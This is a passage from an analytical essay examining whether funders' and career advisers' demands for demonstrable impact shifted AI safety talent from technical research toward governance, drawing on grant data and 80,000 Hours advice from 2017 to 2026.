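EA Funds also didn't require long applications. In *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, MichaelA (2021), a guest manager at one of the funds, wrote that some successful applicants had spent only ten minutes on the form, and that people could apply for money just to work out what to do next. In a comment the following April, MichaelA added that a fund might quickly reject an application if its scope, steps or theory of change weren't clear enough. This suggests that the answers mattered, but the advice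 wasn't specific to any field.

ARM Fund tries to screen out projects that could do serious harm, especially by speeding up AI progress or making dangerous AI look safe. Technical projects seem more likely to do either than a report on liability law. Uncertainty about whether a project would help or harm could therefore count against technical work at one fund and against governance work at another.

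The *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a small fund, fits the impact-demand explanation best. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, launched it in August 2022 as a fund that anyone could give to, meant for "effective, legible work" on extreme risks. Besides meeting Longview's usual criteria, a project had to benefit from having many donors and have a legible theory of impact, meaning a transparent case that a range of donors would appreciate. In 2024 more than half of the money went to civil society groups that were helping to draft the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Longview called these grants "especially well-suited for the Fund".

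Here a funder openly demanded a theory of impact that outsiders could follow, then gave most of a year's money to policy work. Its statement comes about as close as any funder's to the explanation that demands for impact pushed talent toward policy. But legibility may not have decided the grants. A group that advises regulators has good reason not to depend on one rich donor, so the fund's test about having many donors would have favoured these groups too. Legibility was also an extra requirement for this fund, beyond Longview Philanthropy's usual criteria, and the fund gave out only a little over $3.5 million in about four years. In a later version of the test, Longview asked for a case that was public as well as transparent, which groups that advise officials in confidence might struggle to provide.

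Open Philanthropy's later strategy doesn't rank technical work against policy work. Berger and Oehlsen grouped both under the same headings: visibility (finding out what AI systems can do), safeguards and capacity. They described "testing out different theories of change" and adapting as they learned. They were also sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks, even if it had a clear route to becoming law.

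Since then the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has made some very large grants for technical work that is hard to explain. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new organisation doing rigorous alignment research. The funder also approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. It says it is growing so fast because transformative AI may arrive soon and a lot more philanthropic money may be on the way. These grants came too late to affect careers before 2026, but they don't seem like the choices of a funder that needs its grants to be easy to explain.

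### Reasons nobody published

Funders write about the grants they make or would like to make. Muehlhauser's 37 grants were all approved, so nobody can tell from them whether Open Philanthropy turned down technical proposals because their theories of impact were weak.

Rejected applicants often couldn't tell why they had been turned down. Open Philanthropy planned to give no feedback on most first-stage governance applications, and MichaelA warned that busy grantmakers at EA Funds might give none. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy raised its bar because the governance call had attracted so many strong applications, and said it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. A policy group it rejected that autumn may therefore have had a good theory of impact. Grantmakers were evidently scarce in governance as well as in technical safety.

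The reasons funders published may also differ from their motives. A grantmaker who liked a policy proposal because it was easy to grasp would probably write that it was important, and might believe it. The statements are more useful for showing when funders changed their minds. Between 2020 and 2023, for example, Muehlhauser went from having no list of goals to having a list of 12.

Better evidence exists but isn't public. By May 2020 Open Philanthropy had finished one major case study of its own impact and was working on several shorter ones, but Karnofsky said many of them drew on frank conversations with grantees and others and weren't suitable for publication. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants which other funders had turned them down and why they thought it had happened, which is close to the information needed here. It also required applicants to let it publish reviewers'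 scores, but only without any information about the applicant or the project, so outsiders couldn't tell which scores were for governance work and which were for technical work.

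## What career advisers recommended and why

80,000 Hours has recommended AI policy careers since 2017, and for much of that time it listed them ahead of technical safety research. It published its reasons at length because a career adviser, unlike a funder, has to persuade readers. It mostly argued that too few people were doing the work and, later, that governments had begun to hire and act. It also warned repeatedly that people in policy might never find out whether they had helped.

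### Policy as the neglected field

In June 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. He wrote that the number of people doing technical safety research had grown dramatically in a few years, and that policy was just as important but had become relatively more neglected. He thought the work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to put in place, some questions would be harder to settle once more people had a stake in the answers, and advanced AI might arrive suddenly.

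If two fields matter equally and one has far fewer people, an extra person will usually do more good in the smaller one. This argument applies whether or not policy work is easy to explain.

Brundage also recommended long-term policy work over short-term work whose benefits were easier to show, so demonstrable impact was not his main criterion. Short-term issues included liability for driverless cars. Long-term issues were those that highly capable AI would raise, and he guessed that they took up less than 10% of all work on AI policy. He noted that people who worked on existing problems could be surer that the problem was real and that they were helping. He still thought most readers would do more good on the long-term issues, where the stakes were larger and the ideas less developed.

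He couldn't name the best place in government to work, because that depended on policies nobody had proposed yet. He advised people to gain experience and aim for the most senior relevant position. There were few good proposals to promote, so he expected research to be worth more than advocacy for the time being. He also warned that a newcomer could do harm, for instance by telling officials that AI would give them an advantage over rival countries and so encouraging an arms race.

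In a passage that could have diverted people from technical work, Brundage called the move from AI research into policy "particularly exciting" because few people in policy had a strong technical background. He thought people with that background might sometimes influence the field more through policy than through separate technical projects. But he was writing for AI researchers in general, most of whom did not work on safety in 2017. If a specialist in image recognition took his advice, the number of people working on technical safety would not have fallen.

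Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* followed in September. Flynn had commented on a draft of Brundage's guide, and he referred his readers to it for advice on what to study. He differed from Brundage mainly on how soon most of them could be useful. He wanted them to build influence first and act once researchers had worked out which policies were good. He thought they should be ready to move quickly then, because the opportunity might be short.

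That gave students a clear next step. A theory of impact would also have to say what they would do once they had influence, and there Flynn could offer only three or four recommendations he thought safe to make to any government:

- fund safety research
- commit to developing AI for the common good
- avoid arms races
- more tentatively, pay for joint research projects between countries

Even these left most of the work undone. Brundage, whom Flynn quotes in an endnote, pointed out that people could imagine many ways to avoid an arms race but nobody knew which was best.

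Suppose one in ten of Flynn's readers would reach an influential post, and there was an even chance that researchers would have worked out good policies by then. Each reader would have a 5% chance of ending up well placed to help. Students could estimate their chance of reaching such a post from how government careers usually go, but they had almost no basis for estimating when, or whether, the research would be finished.

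An adviser who insisted on a full theory of impact would have had to turn these students away. So if advice like Flynn's drew people into policy in 2017, it did so by letting them start without one. Defenders of the impact-demand explanation could call "get into a position of influence" a loose theory of impact, but a student who took a doctorate in machine learning to be useful later could have offered a similar one.

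One commenter thought Flynn was wrong to wait, because if people worried about AI held back until they were sure, others would get their own policies adopted and gain the influence that comes from being early. The commenter cited China's new national AI strategy, an AI programme at a Washington think tank, and Washington's recent attention to Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI. So at least one person was citing government interest as a reason to go into policy five years before ChatGPT. Because Flynn no longer endorses the post, it is better evidence of what newcomers heard in 2017 than of what he believes now.

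### First place changes hands

In 2018, 80,000 Hours published *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*, which set out a method for choosing a career. Readers were to pick two to four pressing problems, identify the bottlenecks in each, and look for careers that would relieve them. They were then to narrow the list by personal fit and make "quantitative estimates" of how much good the best options would do.

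80,000 Hours plainly asked readers to judge their own career choices by impact. But its method was built around bottlenecks, so it favoured work that was short of people, whether or not the benefits were easy to describe. Of the ten careers it singled out, AI policy and strategy came first and technical safety research second.

A long article from 80,000 Hours on US AI policy careers followed in 2019. 80,000 Hours argued that the US government was likely to be a key actor in how people developed and used AI, and could either prevent or help cause a race in which developers neglected safety. It thought good outcomes were more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects, but it didn't specify a policy for those people to support. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this weakness, calling the path "high-risk, high-reward" and warning that someone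 could follow it for a whole career and have little social impact.

It also thought there was room for hundreds of people, which matters to an organisation with a large audience because a path with only a few openings is no use to most readers. It hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to help Americans enter the field. The article was aimed particularly at people who had attended, or could get into, a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. Only the machine learning students were likely candidates for technical safety, so most of the people it persuaded would probably have been additions to the field rather than people drawn away from technical safety.

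Some time before 2024, 80,000 Hours moved technical safety research to first place in its ranking of careers by impact. It explained in the thread *Which career paths are highest-impact?* that demand for technical safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly in the previous few years. The ranking assumed that a reader would fit every career equally well, and 80,000 Hours called the order "sketchy" because fit usually mattered more.

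80,000 Hours asked about impact throughout, but it shifted its advice toward technical work when employers wanted more engineers, which fits poorly with the idea that demands for impact pushed people toward policy. The organisation did not suggest that technical researchers had become better at explaining what their work was for.

### After ChatGPT

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, 80,000 Hours published a new review of governance careers. It thought people in the field might be starting to agree on some ideas, citing Luke Muehlhauser's list of 12 as an example. But it also wrote that "there's no roadmap here", and that few public proposals were ready for a government to adopt. Several experts had warned that much governance research might turn out to be useless.

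The review divided governance into six kinds of work, including government, research, advocacy and the auditing of AI companies. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy or auditing. It generally advised people early in their careers to build skills, contacts and credentials they could use when an opportunity came, rather than aim for a specific job they thought would have a high impact. This is close to Flynn's advice six years earlier and almost the opposite of asking newcomers to explain, step by step, how their job would reduce risk.

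The same year, Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, listed useful jobs in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Research and engineering on AI safety came first. Work in government and the think tanks that advise it suits generalists, he wrote, "but probably takes a long time to have impact". He didn't yet have many tangible recommendations for governments. He wanted more people to work out what policies might help, but hesitated to recommend this as a main career because it suited only those who needed very little guidance.

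Karnofsky, a senior figure from the largest funder, informally pressed technical researchers in particular about their impact. He reported that most people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) thought a lot of their colleagues' work was useless at best. He told newcomers not to assume their work was helpful because it was called safety research, and suggested taking perhaps a day every few months to think about how it fitted the larger picture. His purpose was to help them choose better research, and he told readers considering any of the jobs on his list that someone would think their work useless or harmful. Some readers may still have concluded that a policy job would be easier to defend.

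### The 2024 change

In August 2024 governance returned to first place. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change:

| Reason | Type |
|---|---|
| Experts were increasingly excited about technical governance, such as rules on computing power and tests for dangerous abilities | Expert opinion |
| Many people with strong technical records were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there | Other people's choices |
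| Governance jobs inside the main AI organisations could strongly affect how the technology develops | Influence |
| The number of jobs had risen sharply, and governments were readier to act | Opportunity |
| Governance was a less developed field than technical research | Neglect |
| Companies were resisting policies meant to reduce risk, so sensible policies might need more advocates | Opposition |
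| Governance can also reduce misuse, lasting totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds | Range of risks |
| Society might have to slow AI development to give technical researchers more time | Time |
| Technical breakthroughs would probably need policies to make sure that developers used them consistently | Need for both fields |

None of these reasons is that governance work is easier to explain. Brundage's main reason in 2017 was that governance work was neglected. The growth in jobs and the readiness of governments are reasons one would expect if government demand was driving the change. They resemble the earlier reason for putting technical research first, which was that employers wanted engineers. The points about time, the range of risks and the need for both fields concern how much governance matters, and they could be true even if nobody could describe a governance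 career convincingly.

Resistance from companies made governance work less likely to succeed. An adviser who favored work with a simple path to results would have seen this as a reason not to recommend governance, but 80,000 Hours took it as a sign that the field needed more people.

A few phrases come closer. The examples of technical governance are concrete, and 80,000 Hours wrote that using policy to get safety methods adopted looked increasingly feasible. But a plan's feasibility is separate from how easy it is to state. "Every country should ban dangerous AI" is easy to state, for example, but getting every country to agree might be impossible.

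The best support for the impact-demand explanation comes later in the same update. 80,000 Hours recalled that when it first recommended governance, the work had largely meant researching "nascent ideas", but that it was now an active field "with lots of concrete ideas". It listed several under debate, including safety cases, in which a company must argue that a model is safe before releasing it, and clearer law on who is liable for harm. Someone who wanted to work on safety cases in 2024 could explain their plan more easily than one of Flynn's readers could in 2017.

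Still, 80,000 Hours didn't give this as a reason for the new ranking, and it was comparing governance careers with how they had looked earlier, not with technical research. Its examples of the change were recent government actions, such as export controls and the EU AI Act. The most likely explanation is that these actions made governance careers easier to explain, which made them more attractive to people asking about impact. If so, demands for impact played a part, but they would have had much less effect if governments had stayed uninterested.

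The nine reasons also include a direct report of people with technical skills choosing governance. Any who would otherwise have done technical safety research were diverted from it, but they chose before the ranking changed, so the new ranking can't have been the cause. The new ranking may have encouraged others to follow. If 80,000 Hours took those later moves as further evidence for governance, its advice and people's behaviour would have reinforced each other.

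Slowing AI development to let technical researchers catch up only helps if enough people are still doing the research, so there is a limit to how far anyone should take the advice. 80,000 Hours wrote that technical research would easily be the best option for many people who were suited to it, and that the boundary between technical research and policy was blurred. It didn't say how much each of its nine reasons mattered, so we can't tell whether it would have made the change without the new government jobs.

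### The adviser's main funder

80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, more than £20 million of this (over 44%) came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The next largest donor gave between £1 million and £2 million. Coefficient Giving has donated every year since 2017 except 2021.

In the early years, Open Philanthropy limited its share of 80,000 Hours' funding. For 2018, it planned to give the smallest of $1.25 million, the amount other donors gave in 2017, and the amount needed to bring 80,000 Hours' bank balance to $3.75 million. The amount from other donors was the smallest, so the grant was $510,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*. Under that rule, 80,000 Hours could get more from Open Philanthropy by attracting other donors, and it gained nothing directly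 by recommending policy careers. But it had to ask for money again the next year, which gave it a reason to keep its largest donor's good opinion.

The funder's staff contributed to the advice from the start. Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, commented on a draft of Brundage's 2017 guide and answered questions in an appendix. According to the guide, he suggested that interested readers spend 50 to 500 hours on an open question to find out whether they could make progress. Asked for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, he named two possibilities. One was the idea that very rapid progress could give a person or an AI system a decisive advantage over everyone else. The other was the idea that aligning AI might be hard and that people had to manage this before building a superintelligent system. Neither is a policy, and the second is at least as good a reason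 to do technical research as to do policy work.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, both then at Open Philanthropy, commented on Flynn's draft. In 2024, 80,000 Hours recommended a post by Open Philanthropy on the kinds of people it wanted in governance, and disclosed in a footnote that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. A former Coefficient Giving employee wrote 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide to grantmaking, as 80,000 Hours disclosed at the top of the guide.

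The funder's influence on the adviser could explain all this, but so could simple agreement between them. An organisation that gets nearly half its money from one source has good reason to take that source's priorities seriously, even if nobody asks it to. But both organisations drew on effective altruism, and their staff read the same arguments and each other's drafts. A funder is also more likely to support an adviser whose judgment it already trusts, so the money could be a result of the agreement.

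The timing doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours was following Open Philanthropy either. 80,000 Hours put policy first in 2018, while most of the governance grants on Muehlhauser's list date from 2020, so it wasn't just following the grants. Its 2024 change came a month after Open Philanthropy opened its governance call, but both may have been responding to the previous two years of government activity. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited large-scale technical proposals, and 80,000 Hours kept governance first. That is a weak sign of independence, since paying for more technical research doesn't mean Open Philanthropy thought governance mattered less. A public disagreement about the two fields, followed by one side changing its mind or a cut in funding, would be much stronger evidence.

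### The advice in 2026

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours' main article on the risks from AI was mostly about systems that might develop goals at odds with human interests. In June 2025 the organization announced wider coverage in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, and by June 2026 it listed extreme concentration of power among its core problems. A technical method that makes AI systems obedient wouldn't by itself stop a small group from using them to seize power, and might even help the group do it. The wider list therefore strengthens the case for governance.

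The site's menu that month still put governance and policy first among AI careers and technical safety research second. But the page called *Top career paths* no longer had a numbered ranking. It presented more than 20 careers and marked six of them as a "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
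- technical governance

80,000 Hours gave the label to one AI career, which needs both technical skills and knowledge of policy. Technical safety research, AI policy research and policy work in the US government didn't get it, so it would be misleading to say that 80,000 Hours now simply prefers policy to technical work. Diversion from technical safety research is most likely in the career that got the label, because many people who could do that job could do the research too.

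In its 2026 reviews of individual policy careers, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the benefits are hard to see. It warns that policy research takes a long time to produce results, and that even after a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference or whether the policy was good. Its review of work in the US government, as of October 2026, describes a long path to influence and a higher risk of doing harm than in most other governance careers.

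When Flynn wrote his post, he thought a lack of ideas was holding the field back, but 80,000 Hours now thinks that putting ideas into practice is often the bigger bottleneck. Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl spread. A staff member who helped write those laws could have given a clear theory of impact beforehand, in which fewer prescriptions would lead to less addiction and fewer deaths. Policy work may still be easier to explain in advance, but warnings like this make it unlikely that 80,000 Hours recommended policy careers because it mistook a clear explanation for a reliable result.

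## What grant totals show

Open Philanthropy's grant totals don't show whether governance gained on technical safety, because the funder filed both fields under one heading, Potential Risks from Advanced AI. In May 2024 it reported more than 240 grants under that heading, worth over $370 million. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put the totals at more than 320 grants and $450 million. The funder also published each grant's amount and date, but to work out governance's share, someone has to sort the grants by hand and decide what to do with those that fit both fields.

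A run of 25 grants in Open Philanthropy's database, mostly from early 2025, shows how much depends on those decisions. Judging by their titles, eight were for governance and came to $14.1 million, including $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Eight were technical and came to $4.2 million. Another eight, worth $9.7 million, are hard to place. Most of that money went to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI development, and to an MIT project on the trends and impacts of AI. The remaining grant has no amount listed. Governance got 50% of the money if none of the unclear grants are counted as governance, and 85% if all of them are. Neither figure represents 2025 as a whole, because the call for technical proposals that Open Philanthropy opened that February had hardly begun to produce grants.

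The category a grant is listed under can also change. GovAI's $3.0 million grant of February 2025 was on the AI list at the time, but Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists it under Global Catastrophic Risks, so a search of only AI grants could miss it. Some of the money most likely to affect careers was never on the AI list. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $2.0 million to BlueDot Impact and $4.25 million to 80,000 Hours, and listed both grants under effective altruism community growth.

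### The 46-fold rise

A dataset posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 has separate figures for the two fields in some years. It covers 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers, laws and new organisations. The table below uses its figures, except for the 2022 estimate for technical safety, which comes from Cotra's 2023 post *New roles on my team*. Cotra ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants.

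| Year | Governance | Technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | no figure | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | no figure | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | no figure | $43.2 million |
| 2018 | $0.4 million | no figure |
| 2019 | no figure | no figure |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | no figure |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $81.7 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | about $25 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | $24.6 million |
| 2024 | no figure | $28 million or about $50 million |

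(For 2024, the lower figure comes from the grants database and the higher one from Open Philanthropy's own statement.)

In the dataset, governance funding rose roughly 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, but 2018 is a very low starting point. The rise to 2023 is 12-fold from 2020 and fivefold from 2021.

The series also skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its largest governance grant of the decade. That grant, $55 million over five years, launched CSET, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It appears elsewhere in the post but not in the series that produces the 46-fold rise. If the comparison starts in 2019 instead of 2018, governance funding falls by about two thirds by 2023.

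The series' figure for 2021, $3.6 million, must be missing some grants too. CSET received $8 million that January, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* (2021), and in August Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million over three years. Together these grants total 13 times the series' figure.

Adding the three CSET grants in the years when Open Philanthropy made them gives a very jagged series. But CSET didn't spend $55 million in 2019. In a 2021 announcement, CSET described its funding of more than $100 million as covering 2019 to 2025, so another way to count is to spread the three grants evenly over those seven years, at about $14.6 million a year. All amounts here are in millions of dollars:

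| Year | Governance series as published | With CSET grants in the year of award | With CSET grants spread over 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | no figure | at least 55.0 | at least 14.6 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.1 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 18.2 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 24.9 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33.0 |

With the grants spread out, governance money jumped in 2019 and then roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023. This is probably the best of the three measures of how many people the money could employ, since a think tank bases its hiring on what it expects to spend each year. It also puts governance ahead in 2023, raising its share of that year's money for the two fields from 43% of the published $43.0 million to 57% of the total with CSET's share added. A fair comparison would also spread out the technical grants, such as the $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy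 gave the University of California, Berkeley, over three years for computing power.

The early date of the CSET funding suggests that government demand after ChatGPT was not the only cause of the move into policy. By 2021, one funder had committed more than $100 million to CSET, an AI policy think tank with more than 50 full-time staff. The rise in 2022 also came mostly before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Open Philanthropy's list for that year has eight grants that are clearly for governance, and seven are dated before the release. The exception is a $239,000 grant for a policy fellowship at Georgetown.

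Grant totals don't establish that demands for impact pushed talent toward policy. Open Philanthropy argued for funding CSET on the grounds that policymakers would need good information and advice as demands for government action became more frequent, though it was hard to foresee which details would matter. The risks it listed included that the grant might be premature and that CSET might do harm by attracting regulation too early. Much of the case rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. If he left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

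So the grant that did most to enlarge AI governance before 2020 had a loose theory of impact, and the funder had doubts about whether the effect would be good. CSET's researchers also seemed to be under little pressure to show results quickly. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, said the funding let them pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". But Open Philanthropy expected governments to want advice, so the grant was an early bet on government demand.

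### What the totals leave out

The $81.7 million in the first table's technical column for 2021 contradicts Cotra, who wrote that the roughly $25 million for 2022 was considerably larger than Open Philanthropy's annual technical giving in the several years before it. Most likely the 2021 figure covers all AI grants, including the two to CSET, which total $46.9 million. That would leave about $35 million for everything else. If so, the dataset puts the CSET grants, which are governance money, in its technical column instead of its governance column.

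The dataset also omits many grants. It lists 79 individual grants from all funders combined, while Open Philanthropy alone had made more than 320 AI grants by May 2025. Its individual grants from Open Philanthropy add up to $177 million, less than 40% of the total the funder reported. The largest category is field-building, at $326 million. It includes training programmes and some government institutes' budgets, and belongs to neither field.

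Much of the smaller funders' money isn't in the governance or technical safety columns either. In the dataset, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42.3 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. The two columns total $43.0 million that year, so about half of what these two funders gave must be in another category or in none.

The grants for 2022 show what a single decision about classification can do. In an export of Open Philanthropy's database, 47 AI grants carry dates in that year and come to $72.3 million. Sorted by title, they look like this:

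- eight governance grants, worth $11.1 million
- 26 technical grants, worth $39.2 million, including training programmes such as MATS
- one grant of $13.3 million to MIT for research on AI trends and impacts
- 12 others, worth $8.7 million, that are hard to place

The $11.1 million is close to the $10.3 million in the LessWrong dataset, which evidently doesn't include the MIT grant under governance. Open Philanthropy might have included it, since in 2020 it judged that more than 90% of an earlier grant to MIT supported governance. Counting the 2022 grant as governance would more than double that year's governance funding, to $24.4 million. Governance's share, leaving aside the 12 unclear grants, would rise from 22% to 38%.

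Technical safety was well ahead in 2022 on either count, though $39.2 million is much more than Cotra's estimate of $25 million. The difference is about the size of a $14.5 million batch of alignment grants dated April 2022, which she may have counted under an earlier year.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. The LessWrong dataset includes the whole amount in that year's technical total of $43.2 million, or 69% of it. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list put the grant in the "35%-90%" band for governance. The only other bands were under 35% and over 90%. Muehlhauser chose these cutoffs for convenience, and his estimates had no official role in budgeting.

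Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) shows why the grant is hard to classify. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. The funder expected the main benefit to come from this partnership. Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was aimed at advancing the state of the art in AI, rather than at safety or governance.

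Here is 2017 recalculated, treating the other $13.2 million in that year's total as technical:

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Governance | Technical | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical | $0 | $43.2 million | 0% |
| 35% governance | $10.5 million | $32.7 million | 24% |
| 90% governance | $27.0 million | $16.2 million | 63% |
| First year's $10 million only, 35% governance | $3.5 million | $19.7 million | 15% |
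| First year's $10 million only, 90% governance | $9.0 million | $14.2 million | 39% |

Governance's share of 2017 funding is zero under one of these treatments and 63% under another. Governance certainly got some money that year, since Open Philanthropy's list has three other 2017 grants at over 90% governance. Its share rose enormously by 2023 if measured from zero, but fell if measured from 63%.

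Large single grants make any trend in these totals hard to see. A straight line fitted to Open Philanthropy's total AI giving from 2015 to 2021, adjusted for inflation, rises by about $9 million a year, but the totals are so uneven that the rise isn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Splitting the totals between two fields makes them smaller and noisier. Moving one CSET grant by a few months could change which field received more money in a given year without affecting anyone's job.

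Open Philanthropy's reasons for the OpenAI grant also bear on the impact-demand explanation. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare it for many possible situations better than funding any particular line of research. It made this grant, like the one to CSET, largely because it wanted to be well placed for whatever happened. These were two of its biggest AI grants in this period, and neither depended on a detailed account of how the work would lower risk.

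### One person for technical grants

In autumn 2023, Cotra said she was the only person on the team who focused mainly on technical research grants, which she had begun making in November 2022. The team had once been larger. Daniel Dewey led the technical programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was managing both of them, as well as Asya Bergal for half her time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other roles in 2021.

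For a while nobody was in charge of the grantmaking. Karnofsky handled the bigger grants, such as those to the research group Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, until both moved on to other work. Cotra took over just as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety. She was soon working full-time on grants for people who had lost the fund's support, before returning to more normal grantmaking in late January 2023.

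Cotra thought technical giving could "pretty readily double or more" if the team had more capacity to evaluate and process grants. She wrote that all of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk teams, including the governance team, were short of staff, but she thought hers was worse off than the others. In the yearly figures, technical funding stayed at about $25 million in 2022 and 2023, while governance funding rose from $10.3 million to $18.4 million. One would expect this pattern if a shortage of staff time had limited technical grants.

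Cotra attributes the shortage mostly to people changing jobs and an emergency nobody had planned for, though it might still have reflected a low opinion of technical research.

Cotra herself pointed out a weakness in the staffing explanation. Open Philanthropy had fewer people working on technical grants in 2022 and 2023 than in 2015 to 2021, yet it gave away considerably more each year. This may be partly because a large grant to an established organisation doesn't take much more work than a small one. Redwood Research alone got $10.7 million in 2022. A short-staffed funder could therefore keep its total up while neglecting individuals and new groups, the applicants whose careers are most likely to depend on a grant.

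Peter Favaloro, who joined Cotra in making technical grants, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme. He also said that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund. Demands for impact could explain this, since some proposals may have fallen short of excellent only because researchers couldn't explain what the work was for, but Favaloro didn't give that reason. Researchers may also have had few proposals ready because there was no open call to write them for.

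Cotra was still leading the technical grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Favaloro built a second team to supplement her work, and a few months after he described these plans, Open Philanthropy opened its February 2025 call. It planned to spend $40 million on the call, more than Cotra's estimate for all of 2022. The funder hired technical grantmakers before it offered this larger sum, which supports the staffing explanation.

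### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The amounts have since become much larger, but the public totals still don't separate technical safety from policy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money, counts 226 grants from Coefficient Giving to AI safety in 2025, totalling roughly $400 million, an average of $1.8 million each. Both figures cover only published grants from two of the organisation's funds. The $40 million technical call would be a tenth of that total, but some of the rest also went to technical work, so the call alone doesn't show technical safety's share.

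Part of the growth may come from a change in how grants were classified. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the total under Open Philanthropy's old AI heading rose by only about $80 million. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that giving across all causes rose by more than half in 2025 to over $1 billion, an increase of roughly $350 million. A real rise in AI safety giving from $80 million a year to $400 million would account for nearly all of that increase. The newer count more likely includes grants that Open Philanthropy used to list under other headings, such as those for training and for groups that work on several catastrophic risks.

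The bulletin's estimates of other funders' AI safety giving in 2025 are about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. These figures may count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview.

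Grants made in 2026 cannot explain careers that people chose by 2025. The division of that money between the fields could again depend on a few decisions. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for a new alignment research organisation is nearly nine times the dataset's governance total for 2023. If the funder does give $1 billion this year, that one grant will account for 16 percentage points of technical safety's share.

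## What was funded within each field

If funders rewarded work that was easy to explain or check, we would expect experiments with measurable results to have gained on theory in technical safety, and campaigns for particular laws to have gained on long-range policy research in governance. Evaluations took most of Open Philanthropy's known technical giving in 2024, as expected, but in governance, researchers far outnumbered the people whose job was to persuade legislators.

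### Evaluations and everything else

In October 2024, Tom Barnes spent a few hours analyzing the grants listed under advanced AI in Open Philanthropy's database for *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*. He marked each grant as policy or non-policy and sorted the non-policy ones by research topic. He classified the grants mostly by name and warned that there were definitely errors.

Barnes counted $28 million in funding for technical safety up to that point in 2024, of which 68% (about $19 million) went to evaluations and benchmarks. The other $9 million went to all remaining work, including interpretability, robustness, forecasting and training, and he projected that this amount would reach $10.8 million by December. The same kinds of work had received $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, so the projected fall over two years was 83%.

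His figure for 2022 is too high as a measure of technical research. Open Philanthropy's whole AI list for that year came to $72.3 million, and Barnes could only have reached $62.1 million by including the $13.3 million grant to MIT for research on AI trends. The year also contains the unusual $14.5 million batch of alignment grants from April. Here is the fall without them:

| Included in the 2022 figure | 2022 | 2024 (projected) | Fall |
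|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Barnes counted | $62.1 million | $10.8 million | 83% |
| Without the MIT grant | $48.8 million | $10.8 million | 78% |
| Without the MIT grant or the April batch | $34.3 million | $10.8 million | 69% |

The 2024 figure of $28 million is too low. A member of Open Philanthropy's technical grants team agreed with most of the analysis but called the figure a modest underestimate, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. Open Philanthropy's own total for 2024 was about $50 million, which would mean that Barnes missed about $22 million. Evaluations' share was 82% if all of the missing money went to them and 38% if none did. In the second case, funding for other work had fallen by half since 2022.

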